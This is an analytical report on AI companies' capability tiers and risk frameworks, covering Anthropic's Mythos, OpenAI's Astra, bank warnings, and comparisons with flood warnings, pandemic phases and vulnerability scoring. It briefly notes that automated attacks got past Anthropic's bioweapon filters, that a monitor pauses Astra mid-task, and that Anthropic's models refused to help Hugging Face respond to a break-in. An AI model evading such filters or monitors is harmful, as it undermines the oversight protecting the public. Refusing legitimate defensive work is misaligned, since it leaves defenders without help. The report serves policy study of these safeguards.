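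Anthropic's argument about competitors changes the calculation for society too. If other companies are likely to cause the same catastrophe anyway, so that one company's pause removes only a fifth of the risk, the pause prevents $20 billion of losses instead of $100 billion and is worthwhile only above a 25% chance. If the pause lets a reckless competitor take the lead, it could even increase the risk. Much of the disagreement is over how much one company's pause would achieve.

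Williams and Freund accept that the problem of competition is real, but they still object to parts of the rewrite:

- A promise to pause raised the cost to Anthropic's reputation of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect.
- An actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have moved others to act.
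- Other companies could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.
- If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.
- Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability.

However, they came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that it be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

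The promise Anthropic abandoned in 2026 was also weaker than many people thought, because it already had exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The next version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own exception for competitors in 2025.

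Astra is partial evidence that a company can slow down alone. OpenAI held back work for several weeks while its competitors continued, and it still released one of the most capable models available. But a delay of a few weeks is much easier to bear than an open-ended pause, so this doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic would accept a delay of a year.

### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

On 18 August, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dates from 2023, as Axios notes, and OpenAI wanted a broader approach that covered training as well as release. The breach gave it good reason to, since the danger had come from a model in testing.

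There was also a dispute about who was applying the existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to Jain. In both accounts, separate people were responsible for cyber and biological risks. Either way, OpenAI still announced about a week later that Astra might be Critical, and gave it that rating on 1 September.

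The new framework does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described it as work in progress. OpenAI's safety newsroom listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI therefore released Astra under the rules it had adopted in April 2025, before any Critical model existed.

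It is too early to tell whether the planned rewrite is a retreat or an improvement. OpenAI's changes in August and September mostly tightened its practices. Sceptics would have a stronger case if the new framework dropped the requirement to halt development at Critical, or let OpenAI release the next Critical model with weaker safeguards than Astra's.

OpenAI may also come to rely less on tiers to trigger safety requirements. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Under that rule, a company would have to justify each training run even if the model hadn't reached a new tier, which could catch dangers that appear before or during testing. But the rule would constrain the company only if somebody could reject the documentation and stop the run.

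## Do governments, customers and the public act on the companies' tiers?

In April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the chiefs of several of the largest US banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic had no risk tier for that ability. The officials seem to have responded to private briefings, a description of what the model could do, and Anthropic's decision not to put it on general sale.

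Five months later, OpenAI did announce a tier, rating Astra Critical. Security agencies and newspapers repeated the rating, but it came with delays and restrictions, shortly after a hacking incident, so it is hard to tell what the word "Critical" itself added. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have given the companies' frameworks some legal weight, but largely let the companies choose their own tiers.

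### ASL-3 and the first High ratings

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it hoped its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that using thresholds to build agreement about the risks "did not play out in practice", although it had seen some effect.

Other companies responded more than governments did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later built filters like those in ASL-3. But Anthropic thought that governments had acted slowly and that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It no longer expected governments to act unprompted as models crossed thresholds.

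Anthropic knows whom it tried to persuade, and reporting success would have been more flattering. But it wrote this assessment while explaining why it had dropped some of its old commitments. It also blamed the political climate as well as the ambiguity of the thresholds, so even a perfectly clear threshold might have failed.

OpenAI gave outsiders some notice of its first High ratings. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that the company warned about biological weapons in June 2025, then released ChatGPT Agent in July with a High rating for biology. Late that year, OpenAI gave a similar warning about cyber capabilities. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max soon scored 76%. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026.

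According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, OpenAI accompanied the February rating with help for defenders, including a trial of trusted access to its cyber tools and credits for using its models. This fits OpenAI's framework, which commits the company to contributing to better cyberdefence once a model is rated High for cyber. If a security team received credits without having heard of the rating, the tier would have helped the team by prompting OpenAI to act rather than by communicating the risk.

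### What Anthropic announced about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after publishing its assessment, and explained why it was withholding the model from general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks with very little human help. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to exploit known flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably.

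In outside testing, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. But it could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox (an isolated test environment). The testers concluded that the model could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security.

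Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

### Did any tier cover the danger?

No tier covered Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, because none of the four thresholds in the policy Anthropic had adopted five days earlier concerned hacking. Anthropic discussed those capabilities in a separate chapter of the system card and stated in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

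Anthropic's conclusions about the dangers that the policy did cover were fairly reassuring. It thought the risk from known chemical or biological weapons was very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones was low, though with substantial uncertainty. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Overall, it found that "catastrophic risks remain low". These conclusions alone would have given no one an obvious reason to summon the heads of the banks.

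The two parts of the announcement are compatible. In its policy, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of attacks on banks could do enormous damage without reaching that level. Anthropic had also just added a note to the policy saying that it might pause a release even when no rule required it.

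### What officials and banks did

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced the model. They wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the possible risks and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called in. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting.

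Officials did this while Anthropic was in court trying to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. They therefore had little reason to do the company a favour, which suggests that they took the warning seriously.

Regulators in other countries soon followed. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers attended the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to talk about conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine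 Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no governance framework to deal with it.

American banks with access to the model began using it to test their own systems, so they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account. Dimon said the model had revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing. But most European regulators and some large European firms had not been able to test it. An executive at one European bank thought the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but said it was "too early to know".

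Other companies could learn about the danger from the officials' reaction. Eight days after the meeting, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to install security updates faster, check their software suppliers, restrict access to their systems and get better at detecting attacks. It acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but treated it as urgent because of the abilities Anthropic had described and because Bessent and Powell had called the meeting.

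The response produced less formal policy. The meeting led to no rules, written record or public statement, according to the legal commentary *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Notice & Comment). Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) judged that turning the White House's meetings with industry into policy would be hard and would depend on agencies such as CISA, the US cyberdefence agency. One security expert told Axios that devices running cargo ships and phone masts are harder to fix than ordinary software.

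Even without new rules, the meeting may have made it riskier for a bank to do nothing. According to the legal commentary, a court could treat a personal warning from the Treasury secretary as a red flag that a company's board must act on. Suppose a breach would cost a bank $1 billion and a precaution costs $60 million. By the cost-loss rule, the precaution is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 6%. If ignoring an official warning would add $200 million in legal costs after a breach, that threshold falls to 5%.

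### The response to Astra

Before the news became public, OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had done so voluntarily.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the small group given Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* that, on the day of the release, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States. Most of these were OpenAI's own actions, so they provide little evidence of how outsiders responded to the rating.

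Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, is a clearer example of an outside body using the tier. Its bulletin *Preparing for Impact* (2026), published the day after the release, told technology organisations and system administrators that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical and that they needed to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. The bulletin also explained what the model could do, so a reader could have responded to that description rather than the rating. It doesn't show whether any administrator changed anything.

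State attorneys general warned Congress about AI and the financial system three weeks after the rating, but the timing alone doesn't connect their warning to Astra. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, places the warning in a longer dispute, in which federal banking agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance. Bankers had also received a warning before OpenAI mentioned the tier. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, urged caution because of an actual break-in, two weeks before the first notice about Astra.

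### Customers and the safeguards

Customers may notice a model's safeguards more than its tier. If OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra during a task, someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company has connected Astra to its own software, the task stops. That company might reasonably choose another model for long overnight jobs, whatever tier OpenAI gave Astra.

Hugging Face had a more serious problem with safeguards while it was dealing with the July break-in. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. Anthropic had no cyber tier, but its safeguards still affected which model a defender chose.

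Anthropic later sold one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Both have the same underlying capabilities, so a capability tier could not help a customer choose between them. The customer would need to know which tasks each version blocks.

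### Did the tiers make a difference?

The table compares the announcements.

| Announcement | What the company said | What it held back | Some responses from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, May 2025 | It could not rule out that a model had reached a weapons threshold | Answers that its filters judged dangerous | Some companies built similar filters; Anthropic saw little government action |
| High for biology and cyber, July 2025 to February 2026 | Models had reached, or might have reached, the lower of two tiers | Help with dangerous requests | News coverage, including one report that treated the rating as an achievement |
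| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major systems; no cyber tier | The whole model, except for about 40 organisations | Meetings of finance officials and bank chiefs; tests by banks |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | First "cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | The release for several weeks, then the most advanced cyber capabilities | ThaiCERT's bulletin; news coverage |

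The Mythos case shows that a company can get officials to act quickly without a tier. It doesn't show that tiers are useless, because the announcements differed in several other ways.

Anthropic privately briefed the government on Mythos and consulted CISA before the announcement. Bessent and Powell met the banks the day Anthropic published the system card, so the private briefings probably did more to prompt the meeting than the public documents did. A private briefing could also have made ASL-3 or Astra's rating more persuasive.

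Withholding the model probably made the warning more believable, since it cost Anthropic sales. But Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described the delay as something Anthropic had agreed to "until our officials have figured everything out". If so, Anthropic withheld the model partly because the government was already concerned, and we can't treat the withholding simply as the cause of that concern.

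The audiences also differed in what they could do about a risk. A bank can install updates and restrict access to its systems, but it can't do much about a novice who might use a model to make a biological weapon. So ASL-3 would have given bank chiefs little to act on even if everyone had understood it. Cyber claims are also easier to check. Anthropic could show a software company a flaw in its own product, but nobody can safely demonstrate that a model helps people build a working weapon.

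By the time OpenAI announced Astra, many officials and firms had already heard the warning about Mythos. Suppose the Mythos announcement persuaded 60 of 100 banks to install updates faster, and Astra's rating then persuaded the same share of the remaining 40. Only 24 more banks would act, so Astra's rating would look less than half as effective. The Hugging Face breach had also put people on guard, which could have made them more willing to believe OpenAI's warning or led them to take precautions before it came.

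Changes in software companies' share prices would not show whether investors were responding to a rating or warning, even though investors react within minutes. Each announcement also included news about a powerful product and, in Astra's case, a delay.

### Where the law uses tiers

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large companies must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They choose the thresholds themselves and decide whether to have more than one tier.

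Whether a company has to publish depends on its size and the size of its training runs, not on its models' tiers. A tier can matter later, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If OpenAI promises certain safeguards for High models and doesn't apply them, the rating could help show that it broke its promise. This also gives companies a reason to define their tiers vaguely, because it is harder to prove that a vague promise was broken.

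New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic counts both laws as a success for its policy because it had wanted governments to adopt this kind of transparency. The idea of a framework did influence governments here, but no model had to reach a threshold for that to happen.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a government tier that triggers extra duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer takes on these duties unless it persuades the European Commission otherwise. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures danger only indirectly. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations normally falls outside the tier, even if it is just as capable as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵.

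The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to tying decisions to the companies' tiers. It asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, or to use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. They should go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. METR (2025), a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code, in which an imaginary developer identifies its risks, analyses them and then decides whether to accept them. Reaching a tier could therefore stop a release, though the company sets the tiers and makes the first judgement.

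Access to models before release has depended less on tiers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, although Anthropic had no cyber tier. When OpenAI reported Astra's possible Critical rating, it also announced that it would test the model with government agencies, so the tier may have prompted the invitation. Both companies seem to have approached the government first.

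### Tiers in the news

Most people will learn about the tiers from news reports, some of which describe them inaccurately. In late 2025, Axios described OpenAI's Critical tier as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly". But under its framework at the time, OpenAI could release a Critical model once it had reduced the risk enough, just as it could release a High one.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Someone who remembered the earlier description could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had broken its own rule or that Astra was no longer Critical.

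Several reports treated OpenAI's capability rating as a measure of risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and ThaiCERT called Critical the highest "risk level". OpenAI had rated what the model could do, and announced the same day that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. The confusion is understandable, because the framework defines Critical capabilities as ones that "present a meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat.

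Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical, but Axios also called it the first model to pose such a risk. Anthropic has no equivalent rating, so it could not have given one to Mythos Preview, whatever the model could do. Mythos Preview's reported ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems looks close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, although the model did not defeat any well-defended system in the outside tests.

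PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Halts New Model Rollout Due to Security Worries* (2026) was partly right. OpenAI expected a delay, but it had not begun to release Astra. It had paused internal work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. In February, Blockchain News misread the first High cyber rating as a security achievement, calling it a "significant stride" in AI security. The tier's name probably contributed to the confusion, since a "high cybersecurity rating" would be good in most other contexts.

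Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, accurately described the tier in one sentence as applying to a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems. We can't tell from these few articles which kind of report is more common or what readers took from them.

### How could researchers test the labels?

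These cases cannot separate the effect of a tier from the effects of everything that came with it. Researchers could do this with an experiment that sends hospital IT managers different versions of the same notice about a new model. One version would give only the tier, another would describe only what the model can do, a third would include both, and a fourth neither. The researchers could then check how many managers in each group installed a pending security update within two weeks, which would be better evidence than asking what they intended to do.

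If 10% of managers would install the update anyway and the tier raised this to 15%, the researchers would need about 700 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also ask participants whether OpenAI may sell a model it has rated Critical, to find out whether the mistake in the news reports is common among people who might have to act on the rating.

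## What makes a warning tier change an official's decision?

Officials act on a tier most reliably when a rule or contract already specifies their response. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of software flaws that attackers have used, with a deadline for fixing each one. The deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them. Everyone could read the same list, so its wording can't explain the gap. The legal duty may be only part of the reason, because CISA also scans agencies' systems for flaws.

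### How emergency managers use warnings

Some emergency managers build tiers into their own plans, which is why those in the United States wanted the Storm Prediction Center not to change its Moderate and High tiers. Others turn a forecaster's rating into instructions for the public. *Sending a message* (Anderson-Berry, Achilles and colleagues, 2018) explains that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issues flood warnings based on measured and predicted river heights. State agencies then add the likely local impacts and advice on what to do, which can take too long. During floods in New South Wales in 2017, many residents received evacuation warnings after their roads had flooded.

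Experienced professionals can still misread a forecast. Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues gave county emergency managers across the United States hypothetical flood and weather scenarios (*How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, 2019). The managers' choices depended partly on how the forecast presented the probabilities and on whether it described outcomes as gains or losses. Even very experienced managers used the same mental shortcuts as the public.

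In *Perception and use of uncertainty in severe weather warnings*, Kox, Gerhold and Ulbrich (2015) surveyed German emergency services. They found no single probability at which staff would start to prepare, and staff tended not to act on low ones. That could be a serious problem for AI risks, where a small chance of catastrophe may justify a modest precaution.

A probability can still be more useful than a category. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Some students received advice similar to a categorical warning, and others were told the chance of freezing. Those given the probability made better decisions overall and trusted the forecast more. But officials preparing for an AI-enabled attack would not know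 the consequences of each choice as exactly as the students did.

### The 2009 flu pandemic

These studies used hypothetical choices, but in 2009 a warning tier affected actual spending. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics. Phase 5 meant a new virus was spreading through communities in at least two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6 meant it was also spreading through communities in another region. Neither phase depended on how ill people became. In May 2009, the UK, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity before moving to the top phase. WHO declared Phase 6 for H1N1 swine flu on 11 June, while describing the pandemic as moderate.

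The UK, Germany and other countries had contracts that entitled them to vaccine once WHO declared Phase 6. The declaration therefore helped set off large orders for an illness that turned out milder than planners had feared. The UK could cancel its order with Baxter, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no break clause, so the UK had to negotiate a smaller order.

The phase doesn't explain every country's decision. The US government committed about $1 billion to vaccines in May, before Phase 6, and Poland bought none even after it.

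It was also reasonable to order vaccine before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be, because manufacturers needed months to produce it. Suppose an order costs £500 million, and there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic in which the vaccine would prevent £10 billion of losses. The order prevents £1 billion of losses on average, so it is worth placing. But if the government could cancel half the order once the pandemic proved mild, it would save £225 million on average. The contracts needed a decision point based on severity as well as a trigger based on spread.

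An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that WHO lacked a consistent and understandable measure of severity, and recommended simpler phases. In 2013, WHO replaced the six numbered phases with four named ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also stopped tying national action to the phases and asked each country to assess its own risk. A global label is now less likely to commit a government to the wrong purchase, but a government that must assess its own risk may act too late.

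A law that tied duties to OpenAI's Critical tier would change officials' decisions. But the tier measures what a model can do before safeguards are applied, so the law could impose the same duties whether a model is well or poorly protected.

### Replacing a severity score with a decision

Computer security teams learn of far more flaws than they can fix at once, so many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9.0 and above critical. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) objected that CVSS gives no clear advice on how to use the scores. The scores are also accurate only to within about half a point. Spring and colleagues estimate that a flaw scoring 8.9 is "really 60% high and 40% critical".

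In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), users answer a few questions about a software flaw to reach a decision. Organisations that write software use a different decision tree from those that install it, because they have different choices to make.

CISA (2022) published a version for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It has four outcomes:

- **Track:** fix the flaw in the normal update cycle.
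- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch more closely for changes.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than usual.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leaders as well and fix it as soon as possible.

We can work through the tree with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records. Attackers could automate an attack and take complete control of a machine, and the flaw scored 10.0. Two questions remain: whether attackers are already using it, and how much essential work and public well-being depend on the affected software. CISA's tree gives these answers:

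| Evidence of attacks | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public method of attack | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Attend | Act | Act |

A hospital whose patient records depend on Log4j should involve supervisors before any attacks, and its leaders once attacks begin. A museum that uses it only for an old catalogue could start with routine updates. The CVSS base score is 10.0 in all nine cases. Users can adjust the score for changing threats and their own circumstances, but they don't have to.

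In June 2026, CISA gave agencies a simpler, legally binding decision tree. *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced a rule that had given agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. An agency's response now depends on whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* maps the 16 possible combinations of answers to five responses.

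Log4Shell is on the list, so agencies have three days to fix it and must also check for intruders, whether or not the machine is exposed. If it were not on the list, they would have three days to fix an exposed machine and 60 days to fix an internal one. A flaw that gives attackers only partial control can also have a three-day deadline if it is listed, exposed and easy to automate, while one that gives total control can wait for the next major upgrade if it is none of these.

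The quality of the tree's decisions depends on the quality of its inputs. The legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws with no available patch. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, from a company that sells its own rating, notes that attackers can combine two flaws that could each wait if considered separately. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, so it's too early to know whether they prevent more break-ins. Spring and colleagues described their trees as hypotheses that needed testing.

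OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra doesn't directly change any agency's deadline, because an AI model's cyber tier isn't one of the four questions. But a more capable model might let attackers automate attacks that used to need a skilled person, which would change the answer to the automation question from no to yes. That change tightens the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other answers. For an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine, the deadline falls from 14 days to three. Agencies could therefore do much more with a notice about which flaws had become easier to automate than with the word "Critical".

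### Naming an action for each audience

OpenAI could follow "Critical for cyber" with a line telling each audience what it might need to do. Software makers might need to review a certain type of code, hospitals to disconnect certain machines, and regulators to ask firms for a plan by a certain date. Advice helped the Swiss hikers know how to respond, and officials also need to know which decisions they are responsible for.

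However, an AI company knows little about a hospital's systems. Its advice could easily be no more specific than "install updates faster", or steer customers towards its own security products. Public agencies are better placed to write the instructions, as Australian emergency services do with flood warnings. The company would need to give the agencies its technical findings in time to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown they can by briefing governments before an announcement.

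### Rating capability and residual risk separately

Separate ratings for a model's capabilities and safeguards would help officials, as separate ratings for a hurricane's wind and water would. A health ministry could see that a model was highly capable in biology but its safeguards had held up well. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that large developers publish an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards in each of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

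A rating of safeguards can quickly go out of date. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological weapons filters. Anthropic reported in October that its automated system then beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. A residual-risk rating based only on the human attempts would have understated the risk.

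A company could reduce this problem by dating the rating and reporting how long different attackers took to get past the safeguards. OpenAI had a fair reason to drop its old grade for the risk remaining after safeguards, but officials still need the information the grade was meant to provide.

### Impacts and probabilities

A tier tells a regulator less than a statement that a model can break into a small company's network without human help, which shows which firms are vulnerable and roughly how. Companies can't always be so specific, though, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Under its current policy, Anthropic would share the most worrying routes to novel weapons with policymakers if a model reached the threshold for such weapons. Officials could then get the detail they need without the company publishing it, but outsiders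 would find it harder to check.

Probabilities would let officials weigh the risk against the downsides of acting. Spring and colleagues argue against using numbers in their own field because numbers are most useful when people have good data and agree on how to measure the risk. AI companies have neither good data on catastrophes nor an agreed way to measure the risk, so a precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement.

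Officials could still make some decisions from a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a company estimates a 0.5–5% chance that its model will contribute to an outbreak costing £1 billion, and a ministry could prevent the outbreak by spending £2 million on extra disease surveillance. That spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%, so the ministry should act even if the lowest estimate is correct. If prevention cost £30 million, the threshold would be 3%, which is within the range, so the ministry would need better evidence. Emergency staff tend to avoid acting on low probabilities, so the notice of a tier change should state the threshold along with the estimate.

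### Agreeing on government responses in advance

Anthropic has proposed a "regulatory ladder", in which requirements increase with risk. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that today's models warrant transparency and basic oversight. More capable ones would need stricter outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight. At the top of the ladder, regulation might resemble that of nuclear energy or finance.

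In July 2026, Anthropic said its *Advanced AI Framework* had met the company's goal of publishing such proposals for policymakers. But the framework has few distinct tiers. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic suggests only that a capability threshold may make sense later.

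The framework does offer a possible trigger based on residual risk. A government agency could act if the company or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To protect companies from abuse of this power, lawmakers could make the agency go to court and forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk, but the agency might then have to wait for somebody else to find the danger. Companies would have a strong reason to choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated ones at random.

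Any trigger also depends on having enough staff to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, test models before their release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed their deadline. If companies had ten models to release and CAISI could finish only four evaluations in time, the other six would reach the deadline untested.

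A more modest proposal would set a procedure without setting policy. After the April meeting about Mythos Preview, Notice & Comment suggested joint guidance on when US financial regulators should call in firms about an AI model. The conditions would include a credible finding that the model was much better than earlier technology at finding or exploiting flaws, and evidence that it had found or exploited flaws in software the firms used. Chief executives would have to attend in person. They would receive a written summary, which they would have to pass to the board's risk committee, and they would have to document their response.

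Regulators may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand documents and a written warning can limit what they do next time. But the commentary seems right that without a summary, each bank's lawyers will write their own version of what the officials meant. The proposal is also less rigid than the vaccine contracts, since regulators could still decide not to hold a meeting.

### Risk reports instead of tiers

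Unlike a label such as ASL-3, Anthropic's Risk Reports give officials an argument they can check for weak assumptions. Under its current policy, the company must assess the risk left after safeguards for every threat a report covers, give an overall judgement and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

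But an official can't tell from a long argument when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It requires a full outside review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which may be private or cover only part of a report. Some reports may get no outside review. The reports can also come too late. For riskier models used only inside the company, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after recognising the added risk. OpenAI took only 27 days from its first warning about Astra to the release.

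Anthropic also still uses tiers, labeling its current protections by ASL. Its compliance framework for California's law assesses capabilities in tiers too, and covers cyberattacks, which the thresholds in its main policy leave out. Keeping both tiers and reports makes sense if a tier alerts an official to a decision and the report provides the evidence for making it.

### An experiment with officials

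Researchers could test these formats on staff at regulators, health ministries and security teams. Each participant would read eight short cases about invented AI models and divide 100 staff hours between possible responses, including saving them for other work. The findings behind each case would be the same for everyone, but the researchers would randomly assign people to see one of three versions:

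- a tier, such as "Critical for cyber"
- an impact statement, such as "can break into a small company's network without human help"
- a tier with a named action, such as "Critical for cyber: fix exposed systems within three days".

A panel of specialists would decide beforehand which responses each case justified. In half the cases, the right choice would be to do nothing new, such as when an IT team receives a High rating for biology. Without those cases, the most frightening version of the warning could score best just by making people do more.

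Suppose people choose well in 50% of cases when they see only the tier and in 60% when they see a better version of the warning. If each person's answers are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), the researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To see whether people do what they say, the researchers could end the study by offering participants a free security check of their own systems and recording who accepts.

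They could also add a fourth group that saw the named action without the tier. If this group made decisions as good as those of the group that saw both, the tier would be adding little to the named action for these readers.
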